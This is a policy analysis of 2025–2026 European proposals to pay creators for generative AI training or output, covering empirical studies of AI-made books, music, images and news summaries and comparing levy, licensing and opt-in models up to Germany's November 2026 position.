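Geiger (2025), in *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, presented the developed model at the Munich symposium. He described training under it as "permitted-but-paid". Commercial developers could train on any work, and the payment would replace the opt-out in Article 4. Only authors would receive the money, through compulsory collective management. They could still object on moral grounds in limited cases, such as use of their works for discriminatory purposes.

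Geiger's main legal support was a 1971 decision of the German Constitutional Court on schoolbooks. The court held that the public's interest in access to works can justify taking away an author's right to forbid a use, but that this does not mean the author must also provide the work for free. Geiger took private copying levies, which raised about €1.05 billion worldwide in 2018, as evidence that a flat payment can bring in substantial revenue.

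Pukas also proposed replacing the opt-out with a statutory claim to payment and worked out detailed provisions for it. A report that the European Parliament released in December 2025 supported this approach, calling compulsory statutory licensing for training the most workable model, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025). Both approaches therefore had developed proposals by the time the Commission opened its consultation in 2026.

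### Training and output compared

| | Payment for training | Payment for output |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to prove | That a developer trained on protected works, or on works of that kind | That a provider offers a system that can produce competing content |
| Which law applies | That of the country where the copying takes place | That of the country where people can use the system |
| Incentive to train abroad | Yes, if the charge applies only to training in the EU | None from the charge itself |
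| Link to an act that copyright covers | Copying during training | Often none |

Payment for output and payment for training differ less in what must be proved than supporters of output-based remuneration sometimes suggest. A flat payment for training can also do without evidence about individual works. Pukas, like Staats, would make it depend on whether a type of work is generally suitable for training. But a collecting society would still have to establish who trained a model and where, while anyone can see that an AI service is on sale in Germany. The society cannot see from outside how much content the service generates or how much it earns, so payment for output needs a duty to report these figures and a way to check them.

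Payment for output has a clearer advantage over payment for training when it comes to which country's law applies. Senftleben pointed to Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI in London, which had raised the question of whether the disputed training took place in the UK. He argued that people can generate output in every country where a provider offers its system, so each of those countries has something to regulate. Geiger, who preferred payment for training, accepted that an output levy has the advantage when developers train outside the EU. Drexl doubted that using an AI system in a market already counts as communicating the original works to the public there. Without such a communication, people's use of the service in Germany does not by itself make existing copyright law applicable, so the new claim has to specify that use as its trigger.

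A charge only on training in the EU would give AI providers a reason to train elsewhere. A European company that trains at home would pay, while an American competitor that trains abroad could sell the same kind of service in Munich without paying. Senftleben argued in 2023 that a levy on output avoids this disadvantage because it applies to all providers on the EU market. A provider could still raise its prices or withdraw from Europe, but it could not avoid the levy by moving its training.

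Geiger saw a different danger to Europe, that developers would avoid the EU because they can't tell which works they may use. He thought big companies cope with this uncertainty better than start-ups, and that a paid exception would remove it. This is a good argument against the opt-out but a weaker one against payment for output, because Senftleben and Drexl both combined such payment with wider permission to train. Neither side supported its expectations with data on where companies had moved their training.

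The link to copyright is the strongest argument for charging at the training stage, since EU law has long had exceptions that permit copying in return for payment. Geiger considered this a safer basis than Senftleben's paying public domain. In a December 2023 review for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, he predicted that defenders of a free public domain would welcome more money for authors but resist a charge on using ideas that belong to everyone.

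The three supporters of output-based remuneration dealt with this weakness in different ways. Staats would create a new exclusive right so that generating output counts as a use of the works, while Drexl would drop the requirement of a use. Under Senftleben's compromise, the output payment also covers the use of a work for training as long as the rights holder stays in the scheme. This connects the payment to copying, but someone has to record which authors have left, and developers have to respect that list. An author who leaves can enforce her refusal only where the law requires permission for training, which brings back the problem of training in the United States that payment for output was supposed to avoid.

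## Evidence that AI-made works take income from human ones

The German proposal would make providers pay for output that competes with human works. Senftleben, Drexl and de la Durantaye all expected this competition to reduce authors' income, but they relied on legal and economic reasoning. Researchers and companies have since published measurements for books, music, images and news, with a different thing measured in each field.

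Preference is what people choose when they compare AI content with human work. Supply is the amount of AI content that reaches a market. Displacement happens when a buyer takes AI content instead of a human work, and lost income is the resulting fall in human creators' earnings. Evidence of one does not establish the others. Listeners may like an AI song in a test but never play it at home, and a photographer who sells fewer stock pictures may make up the difference by photographing weddings.

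### Books and other texts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether readers prefer human or AI writing. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and human writers with a master's degree in creative writing produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prominent authors, among them Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one and the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 experts with the same kind of degree as the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public, who together made 10,920 judgments.

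In one condition, the models received only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. They did this for 30 of the authors.

The researchers reported odds ratios, which they calculated by dividing the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio above 1 means readers chose the AI passage more often, but this calculation makes their preference look stronger than it was. The percentages below show roughly how often readers picked the AI passage.

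| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Expert readers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

General readers preferred the quality of AI prose to human writing even without fine-tuning, while experts preferred it only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3 percent of what the writers would have charged for the same length. The $81 does not include the human work of turning raw output into a publishable novel.

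The experiment shows that AI can produce short passages that many readers prefer, but participants did not have to pay for a passage, finish a book or choose between a famous author and an unknown one. The models date from 2024, so the results for prompting may understate what current models can do.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 genre-fiction e-books, nearly all self-published, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through an AI detector and matched the results with daily sales figures from a major publisher's data. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the titles but earned 11.3 percent of the revenue around their launch. Their share of copies sold in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent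 in the second quarter of 2026.

These figures show the supply of books with AI text and their growing market share. To look for harm to other authors, the researchers compared what books earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books without any detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. Revenue per human-written book there rose by 35 percent. The researchers call the general pattern dilution, meaning that the number of books grows faster than reader spending, so revenue per book falls.

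They also reported that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. That comparison is weaker evidence because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and accumulates older titles, which usually sell less than new ones. Comparing the same launch period for every book avoids this problem.

Even the better comparison is observational, as the researchers acknowledged. Genres differ in many ways, and a surge of new human-written novels could also reduce revenue per title. Some books in the human group may also contain AI text, since an earlier version of the same detector recognised only 3 percent of the passages written by fine-tuned models in the reader experiment.

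People publish the AI books, so the winners include human authors as well as companies. Of 385 authors who continued to release books with substantial AI text, 287 increased their monthly output. One author name earned $1.7 million from eight such titles, before Amazon's commission. Total revenue in the sample grew, and readers may have gained from lower prices and more choice. The study is good evidence that authors who write without AI face displacement in this market, but it does not show that authors as a group earn less.

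### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. It received about 60,000 of them a day in January 2026 and nearly 75,000 a day in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. Deezer's own *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the number had reached nearly 90,000 a day by October, and that these tracks made up more than half of all new music on peak days.

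Listening to these tracks is much lower, at 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI music in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload music and use software to play it repeatedly so they can collect royalties. If the same rate of fraud still applied, genuine plays of AI music would make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams on the service.

Apple Music's figures look similar. AppleInsider reported in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were fully AI-generated, but that these tracks drew less than 0.5 percent of listening.

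Streaming services usually pay out a fixed share of their revenue in proportion to plays. If AI tracks account for 0.45 percent of the plays that earn royalties, and total revenue stays the same, everyone else's royalties fall by about 0.45 percent. Deezer does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, so the current loss there is probably small. Fraud that a service misses takes money from musicians even though no listener has chosen an AI song over theirs.

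The low share does not show what people would play if services treated all music alike, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Many people have saved AI tracks on other services. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that almost 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from competitors in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track was enough to count, so these people may listen to very little AI music.

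In a 2025 blind test for Deezer, 97 percent of participants could not tell two AI songs from one human song, so the music itself may not put listeners off. But 41 percent of streaming users in the 2026 survey wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025. If platforms label AI music, its share of listening may depend as much on these attitudes as on its quality.

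### Forecasts of lost music income

The best-known estimates of lost income in music are forecasts. CISAC, the international umbrella body of collecting societies, commissioned one from the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Wendel's summary, it put nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue at risk by 2028, which could amount to €4 billion. GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM commissioned an earlier forecast from the consultancy Goldmedia, published in January 2024, which put 27 percent of music creators' income at risk by 2028.

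The societies have a financial interest in an output payment, so the assumptions need checking. CISAC forecasts that AI music will earn about 20 percent of streaming platforms' revenue in 2028. To reach that level, its share of streams would have to grow more than fortyfold on Apple Music and roughly sevenfold from the top of the current range on Deezer.

The forecast share is even larger, about 60 percent, for music libraries, which sell ready-made background music to film and advertising producers. Streaming figures cannot be used to check this part of the forecast, because they do not cover such sales. If an advertising agency generates a jingle instead of licensing one, a composer may lose a sale, but Deezer's figures will not include it.

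### Images and freelance work

A rule on a large stock image marketplace gave researchers an unusually good way to test whether AI-generated images displace human-made ones. In December 2022, the platform announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, but it kept AI out of certain markets (Goldberg 2026, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*). Researchers could therefore compare changes in the open and closed markets over the same period. This comparison largely removes the effect of any slump in demand for all stock images, because such a slump would affect both kinds of market.

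Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found that AI images replaced some non-AI images and reduced their production. The quality and variety of the images on sale increased, which benefited buyers. Because the study covers only one platform, it cannot show whether artists who stopped uploading there lost income overall or found better-paid work elsewhere.

The evidence on commissioned art is more mixed. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared a Chinese platform where customers order artwork from freelancers before and after the sudden leak of a capable image model. Average prices fell, but the number of orders and total revenue rose. Illustrators who used the model to complete more orders could earn more, while those who kept drawing everything by hand faced lower prices. The study covers the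 first generation of these tools, and the effects may have changed since.

Freelancers describe similar pressure on prices. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. Clients who know that AI makes a job faster can base the price on the shorter time. The interviews can explain how a freelancer might produce more without earning more, but a sample of 30 cannot show how common this is or how much money people have lost.

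### News and AI search summaries

News publishers face a different kind of competition. Google's AI Overviews answer questions at the top of the search page, using information the search engine has just retrieved from websites. Readers who are satisfied with the answer don't visit those sites, so the publishers lose a chance to show them advertising or sell them a subscription.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) measured this effect in a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up. A control group saw Google as usual, and a smaller third group used Google's conversational AI Mode.

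In searches where Google would have shown an overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not, a fall of 38 percent. Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8 percent in an updated account from August 2026. Links inside the overviews brought about 8 percent of all clicks, and the people who clicked through stayed on the sites no longer than people without overviews. Removing the overviews did not make participants less satisfied with their searches.

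People were randomly assigned to see the overviews or not, so the experiment is strong evidence that the overviews cause people to visit fewer websites. It covered all kinds of sites, including shops and encyclopaedias, and did not measure news publishers' income.

Studies of particular sites suggest that the effect varies. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions in 2024, when Google showed overviews by default in the United States but not yet in the EU. English articles lost about 5 percent of their visits from search engines. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 15 percent, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) still quotes that figure. The 5 percent estimate covers readers worldwide, but only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from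 the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole decline, their visits from search would have fallen by roughly 12 to 14 percent. The paper also cites research on Reddit, where comments increased after overviews appeared, possibly because Google's summaries often link to it.

The available figures for news sites mostly describe trends. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33 percent between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). The institute said it was unclear how much of this was due to AI Overviews, since Google had largely kept them out of searches on hard news. Publishers of recipes, horoscopes or television listings were more exposed. The news executives the institute surveyed expected search traffic to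 fall by 43 percent within three years.

Lost search visits also overstate the fall in total readership. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites Chartbeat figures showing that publishers' average weekly page views fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considered normal for a year with fewer elections. Readers also arrive through apps, newsletters and bookmarks, so a newspaper with many loyal subscribers can lose a third of its Google visits but a much smaller share of its income.

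Chatbots have not made up for the visits that websites have lost. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that people followed a link to another website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. People also made fewer conventional searches after they started using ChatGPT. Sites that depend on advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, which is a particular disadvantage for free newspapers.

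Evidence of damage to jobs is weaker. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff after its search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025. That period begins seven months before ChatGPT's release, so AI may explain only part of the decline. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found no disproportionate fall in publishers' advertisements for editorial jobs. Its main analysis ends in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, so it mostly measures the effect of chatbots.

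Zhao and Berman also found that blocking AI crawlers can reduce a news site's traffic. About three quarters of the largest news publishers had blocked them through robots.txt, and weekly visits to those sites fell by about 7 percent within six weeks compared with sites that had not. Their estimate for human visitors alone was similar but less precise. If the effect is real, a newspaper that opts out to protect its work may lose readers.

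### Measuring harm to set a rate

To match the payment to the harm, lawmakers would need to estimate what human creators would have earned without AI output. The best starting point is to compare otherwise similar markets with and without AI, as in the stock image study. Such comparisons will become rarer as AI reaches every market, so data from before its arrival are valuable.

The estimate would have to cover people's income, including fees from clients, because sales figures for single books or songs miss work that authors move elsewhere. It would also have to separate AI from other causes. Suppose novelists earn €100 million less in a year than before. If €60 million of the fall is due to readers spending less on all entertainment, AI can explain at most €40 million. Part of that may have gone to other novelists who write with AI tools. Lawmakers would have to make a political choice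 about whether to count this part as harm. They would face the same kind of choice about whether a search summary "competes" with the article it summarizes, since press reports of the German proposal don't define the term.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States or from global platforms. A European rate would need figures by country and profession, since a German translator and an American romance novelist sell in very different markets. It would also need regular updates. In the Amazon sample, the share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost zero to a fifth in about three years, so a rate based on the harm in 2023 would already have been badly out of date.

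Once AI providers pay creators, lower sales of human works would not necessarily mean lower incomes. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) uses an economic model, without market data, in which creators receive part of the revenue from AI content. In the model, demand shifts further towards AI, but creators end up better off because the payments exceed their lost sales. Consumers end up worse off. If a lawmaker in such a market set the payment rate by looking only at sales of human works, the harm would seem to grow after every payment, and the lawmaker would keep raising the rate even though creators' incomes had already recovered.

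## The EU consultation of 2026 and the rival payment models

In their coalition agreement of spring 2025, about a year and a half before the German government proposed a charge on output, the conservative CDU and CSU and the Social Democrats wrote that authors must receive appropriate payment for the use of their works in developing generative AI. This commitment concerned training, and it did not specify whether the money should come from licences, a levy or another source.

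### The debate in Berlin

Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig at first hoped that the licensing market would solve the problem. At a copyright conference in Berlin on 10 November 2025, she said that she wanted authors to be paid appropriately and that this was mainly a task for the EU. She added that Germany would have to discuss changing the law if the licensing market did not pick up noticeably. *Neuer Wind im politischen Diskurs* (2025), a press release from the conference organiser, Initiative Urheberrecht, quotes the warning.

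Robert Staats of VG Wort presented his proposed right over AI output at the same event, and officials responsible for justice, culture and digital policy sat on a later panel. Hubig returned to the conference a year later and outlined a payment for output herself.

On 25 February 2026, the culture committee of the German parliament held a hearing on AI and copyright. GEMA and Initiative Urheberrecht, which represents about 140,000 authors and performers, both wanted the law to cover training and output. In its written statement, *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), Initiative Urheberrecht asked for a licence requirement for training and an additional payment for output based on Staats's model.

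De la Durantaye wanted different rules for different stages of AI development. She argued that base models, the general-purpose models on which developers build products, do not replace human works, and that society benefits if companies publish them openly, because outsiders can then check them for risks and small firms can build on them. She therefore wanted to extend the research exception, which rights holders cannot opt out of, to the training of open base models. A company could fund a research project that trains a model without paying for licences and releases it to everyone. A company that kept its model to itself would have to license at least part of the data. Authors would receive money from licences for specialised training data and from her proposed levy on AI companies' revenue.

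Her distinction works well for a company that turns an open model into a song generator. It is harder to apply to OpenAI, which develops its own models and sells them to the public as ChatGPT. In the reader experiment, members of the public rated the prose of such models above human writing. A base model may not compete with novelists before it is turned into a chatbot, but the chatbot uses the same parameters to write. This supports charging commercial services, as she proposed, but it weakens the case for treating the training of their models as harmless.

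De la Durantaye wanted to widen the research exception, while Initiative Urheberrecht wanted to narrow it. Both relied on the Hamburg rulings on LAION. De la Durantaye welcomed them as confirmation that someone who publishes a dataset openly can use the exception. Initiative Urheberrecht saw a loophole that lets companies leave the copying to supposedly non-commercial bodies and later use the results commercially. The danger to authors is greater if lawmakers widen the exception without introducing the levy, since authors would lose control over more training and get nothing in return.

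### The European Parliament's resolution

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for new rules on licensing copyrighted works for generative AI. Members adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, led the work on the text as rapporteur. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

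In their resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence – opportunities and challenges* (2026), members of the European Parliament agreed with supporters of output-based remuneration that AI competes directly with creators by producing cheap content that mimics their work. But they chose voluntary licensing as the remedy, although a report that Parliament had released three months earlier had recommended compulsory licences. Rights holders would remain free to decide whether to license their works to AI companies and at what price.

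To strengthen their bargaining position, Parliament asked the Commission for several measures:

- The Commission would help collecting societies and AI companies reach voluntary licensing agreements for each sector, which individual creators could also join.
- The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, would manage a list of opt-outs in a few standard formats.
- Providers would have to disclose which protected works they used. If they failed to do so fully, courts would presume that they had used the works, and the provider would have to prove otherwise.
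- EU copyright law would apply to every model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. Models that did not comply would lose access to the market.

The presumption would help an author who suspects that a developer used her novel but cannot see the training data, because she would no longer need to find passages of it in the output. The rule on market access extends existing copyright law to training in the United States, whereas a charge on output would create a new claim.

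Parliament made two exceptions to its preference for negotiated prices. It asked the Commission to look for a way to pay rights holders immediately for past uses, since a licence negotiated now cannot undo the copying. It also asked for mechanisms to make providers compensate news outlets if AI systems demonstrably divert traffic and revenue from them. Because this second payment would address competition, an outlet would have to show lost revenue but not that an AI answer copied its article. The experiments on Google's AI Overviews did not measure lost revenue.

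Parliament's clearest warning to supporters of a levy is in paragraph 21, where it opposed any framework in which AI providers obtain a "global licence" for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Read narrowly, this does not rule out a payment for output if rights holders can still refuse to let their work be used for training. But members also wanted negotiations to determine the value of protected content, which is hard to reconcile with any uniform rate.

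The Commission answered cautiously in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It said it would explore measures to make licences easier to conclude and to help rights holders enforce their rights, and that payments should take account of a work's market value. It did not mention a levy. The Commission was also finishing a study of an opt-out register that would recognise works by digital fingerprints, which software calculates from the content itself. Unlike robots.txt, such a register could protect a song on any website if developers checked it before training.

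### What the Commission asked

The Commission consulted the public in two rounds. The first, the call for evidence, ran from 13 May to 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), the Commission wanted to know whether rights holders get enough information about training data and whether AI licensing needs further support. Mann reports in *EC consults on copyright update* (2026) that the Commission was also reviewing whether the 2019 directive had improved licensing practices and made the copyright market fairer.

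The Commission wanted to improve creators' pay while "making it easier for providers of generative AI to access copyright-protected content". In a 2025 paper, the Presidency of the Council of the EU had already called for both proper remuneration for creators and competitive access to good data for AI developers of all sizes.

The two aims conflict under the current rules. A stricter opt-out system gives rights holders something to sell but reduces the material developers can use freely, while a wider exception makes access easier but removes developers' reason to buy licences. A new payment could serve both aims if developers received broader permission to train in return, which is why several payment models submitted to the Commission include this exchange.

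After the call for evidence closed, MLex reported that the 442 responses showed no agreement on how to balance the two aims. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, insisted in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) on keeping training and output legally separate, and presented transparency about training data as a proportionate compromise.

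The second round, a targeted consultation, ran from 29 September to 3 November. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) lists the consultation's four subjects: AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. The Commission invited national authorities, rights holders, AI companies, collecting societies and research organisations to respond.

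The questionnaire for the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* had three parts on AI, with headings on generative AI in general, licensing and enforcement, and AI imitations of performers. These headings suggest that the Commission was thinking mainly about making existing rights work better, though a government that wanted a levy could propose one.

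The part on music payments concerned fees for recordings by people from outside the EU, the same kind of fee that Senftleben had used as a model for his levy on output. If lawmakers introduced any payment for output, they would similarly have to decide whether American or Japanese authors receive a share.

### Relying on the licensing market

The model closest to existing law keeps the opt-out and is meant to make licences more common. An illustrator who shows her pictures on a free website would still have to opt out before she could sell a licence.

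The measures Parliament requested would make this easier for her. She could enter her pictures in an opt-out register and join a collective licence, and a presumption of use would help her if a developer ignored the opt-out. In theory, she would also keep control over the price, but a developer that considers her pictures too expensive can train on someone else's.

Supporters of collective payment doubt that better rules would bring licences to people like her. *Sharing the Value of AI training*, a discussion paper of 10 November 2026 from the digital policy think tank Open Future, argues that even a well-functioning market cannot reach most of the content developers train on. Deals between the largest AI companies and the largest rights holders also leave out small AI developers, which can't afford to license a comparable catalogue.

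Collective licences could reduce this problem, but as long as they are voluntary, a developer can decline to buy one. Whether Hubig's condition of November 2025 was met therefore depended on developers as well as on authors and collecting societies.

### An opt-in rule

Initiative Urheberrecht wanted an opt-in rule, under which developers may not train on the illustrator's pictures unless she or someone acting for her has agreed. Article 4, by contrast, permits this use if she does nothing.

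The alliance argued that the opt-out currently fails at every step, from marking all copies of a work to checking developers' compliance and punishing violations. It added that nearly all rights holders would opt out if they could do so effectively, so refusal would be the norm and requiring millions of people to declare it would make little sense.

Initiative Urheberrecht suggested that rights holders could give consent through collective licences in fields where individual ones are hard to arrange, such as journalism, and through individual licences for large or especially valuable collections. Its proposed payment for output would be added to these licences and would not replace consent. The alliance also demanded payment for past training and warned that time limits for legal claims were running out.

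An opt-in rule gives rights holders the strongest position in theory but makes access harder for developers. A novelist may have died without known heirs, and millions of forum posts have authors nobody can contact. Developers would have to leave out such material unless a collecting society could license it on the authors' behalf. Like other rules on training, an opt-in rule would not by itself stop copying in the United States.

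Germany would also struggle to introduce the rule alone, because the 2019 directive obliges it to keep the exception for commercial mining. Initiative Urheberrecht wanted the German parliament to clarify that this exception doesn't cover commercial AI training. But if the EU's Court of Justice decided that it does, a German opt-in rule would conflict with EU law, so changing the directive would be safer. Denmark could become an ally, since its culture minister supports an expert group's recommendation to return to an opt-in system, according to the alliance.

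### Mistral's content levy

The French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained the idea in the *Financial Times*. Companies that offer AI models commercially in Europe would pay a share of their revenue into a European fund, which would finance new content and support the cultural sector. In return, the companies would no longer risk lawsuits for training on material openly accessible on the web.

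Mistral has reasons to ask for a charge on its own industry. It develops models in Europe, where it has to respect opt-outs and rights holders can easily sue it. A levy on sales would also apply to its American and Chinese competitors, and a fixed percentage is easier to plan for than an unknown number of lawsuits.

The illustrator would get less certainty than Mistral. A fund for new work might finance her next book, but it would not owe her anything for the pictures companies had already trained on. She would also lose much of her power to refuse the use of her work, because she could not sue over publicly accessible pictures.

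### Open Future's collective mechanism

Open Future, a think tank, turned Mistral's idea into a legal claim for creators. It consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, but takes sole responsibility for the proposal.

A company that commercially supplies access to an AI model in the EU would have to pay if the model's training included publicly available content, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. It would pay a single EU fund a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying model access. In exchange, developers could train on publicly available content even if rights holders had opted out under Article 4.

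Open Future describes this as payment for training, but the obligation arises from selling access to a model. Copying during training gives the payment a link to copyright, which payment for output often lacks, and the sale links it to the EU even if the training took place elsewhere.

The charge would also be based on revenue rather than on competing output. At a rate of 2 percent, a provider that earns €500 million a year from selling model access in the EU would pay €10 million, whether its customers used the model to write novels or to sort invoices. Nobody would have to decide which output competes with human works, but harmless uses would be charged at the same rate as harmful ones.

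Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Authors and performers could not waive their claim, so a publisher could not make an author sign it away. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters, because developers also train on material that these institutions maintain. Open Future did not specify the shares. If the institutions' share were 30 percent, they would receive €3 million of the €10 million in the example, and creators and other rights holders would receive the remaining €7 million.

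The illustrator could expect some money without negotiating, but she could keep her pictures out of training only by restricting access to them, for instance with a paywall. Material behind such barriers would stay outside the mechanism, and its owners could continue to license it. This suits a newspaper with many subscribers, but an illustrator who needs a free portfolio to attract clients could not keep it public and also refuse to have it used for training.

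The mechanism would not cover services that retrieve web content to answer a question, such as AI search summaries. Publishers would keep whatever rights they have against those services, but the fund would not compensate them specifically for lost visits.

Research would be exempt, as would developing a model and releasing it under an open-source licence. The duty to pay would begin when someone supplied such a model commercially. The questions Open Future has yet to settle include exactly where to draw this boundary and how to calculate the charge when a company does not sell access to a model separately, as when it builds its own model into a search engine or office software.

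This model goes furthest towards the Commission's aim of easier access. It also conflicts most directly with Parliament's resolution, because it would replace the right to refuse with payment at a common rate for everything publicly available.

### A fund without a claim, and a tax

Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind widely used free licences, proposed a levy to support freely accessible knowledge. Its *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October, calls for a general fund for the "open information ecosystem" but rejects a right to remuneration, so authors would have no legal claim to a share. Creative Commons also asked for a common opt-out standard and an EU register, so paying the levy would not necessarily allow developers to ignore opt-outs.

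Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger of the CDU, suggested a different kind of charge in October 2026. He wanted to tax revenue from AI in Germany and use the money to pay for changes in the labour market, according to *Digitalminister will KI-Umsätze besteuern* (2026). The tax has no connection to copyright, and the state would receive the money. A translator who lost work to AI might benefit from retraining but would have no claim as an author. The tax also would not affect her right to refuse the use of her work for AI training.

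The tax and a copyright payment could still fall on the same revenue. If a provider had to pay 2 percent to a copyright fund and 3 percent in tax on €100 million of German revenue, it would owe €5 million in total. The two charges serve different purposes, but companies would have to consider their combined cost when setting prices.

### The models compared

The German row below follows the press reports of November 2026.

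| Model | What triggers payment | Who pays | Who receives the money | Effect on the right to refuse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing market with opt-outs | A licence contract | The developer that wants the works | The rights holder who grants the licence | Remains, but only for those who opt out |
| Opt-in rule | A licence contract, required before training | The developer that wants the works | The rights holder who grants the licence, directly or through a collecting society | Strengthened, because silence counts as refusal |
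| Mistral's content levy | Offering AI models commercially in Europe | Commercial model providers | A European fund for new content and culture | Weakened for openly accessible works |
| Open Future's mechanism | Supplying access to a model commercially in the EU | Companies that supply the access | Creators, other rights holders, and institutions that maintain public content | Lost for publicly available works, kept for those behind access barriers |
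| Creative Commons' fund | A levy whose trigger is still open | Still open | The open information ecosystem, with no individual claims | Remains, with a proposed EU register |
| German proposal | Generating content that competes with human works | Providers of generative AI | Rights holders who allow free training, through collecting societies | Remains, but those who object get no share and negotiate their own licences |
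| Wildberger's tax | Earning revenue from AI in Germany | Companies with that revenue | The state, for labour-market change | None |

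## What the German government proposed in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig outlined a payment for AI output at the annual copyright conference that Initiative Urheberrecht (2026) held in Berlin. At the previous year's conference, she had still hoped that the licensing market would get authors paid.

According to KIberblick, Hubig wanted the payment to depend on where AI generates content, whether or not that content is recognisable, so that EU law would apply no matter where the developer trained the model. She concluded from GEMA's case against Suno that a rule covering only training would not go far enough.

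Her reasoning explains why the EU could charge for generation, but not why rights holders should receive the money when the output contains nothing of theirs. The government's position paper implies an answer by reserving the money for rights holders who let developers train on their works for free. The payment then resembles a delayed fee for training, which the provider pays when its system generates something.

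### The terms of the position

Because the government had not published the paper by 28 November, the account below relies on press reports. Most of them repeat a dpa report from 27 November, which Der Aktionär reproduces, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

According to Unternehmen-Heute, a justice ministry spokesman told the rival agency dts on the same day that the government considered it important for authors to share appropriately in the value that generative AI creates. This confirms the proposal's aim, but dts reported the terms only as hearsay.

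The press reports also do not specify which round of the European Commission's consultation Germany was answering. The targeted questionnaire, which has three parts on AI, is more likely. It closed on 3 November, so if Germany met the deadline, the Commission already had Germany's position when Hubig gave her speech.

Providers of generative AI services would pay rights holders when their systems produce content that competes with human works. Schwarzkopp gives Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria as examples from music. Customers would owe nothing directly, though KIberblick expects providers to pass the cost on in their prices.

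Collecting societies would pass the money on to rights holders, who should get "a fair share of the value created" by the use of AI systems in the EU, in the words Schwarzkopp quotes. The ministry spokesman talked about authors, but "rights holders" also includes publishers and record labels. Drexl's model would reserve the money for authors, but the German terms as reported do not.

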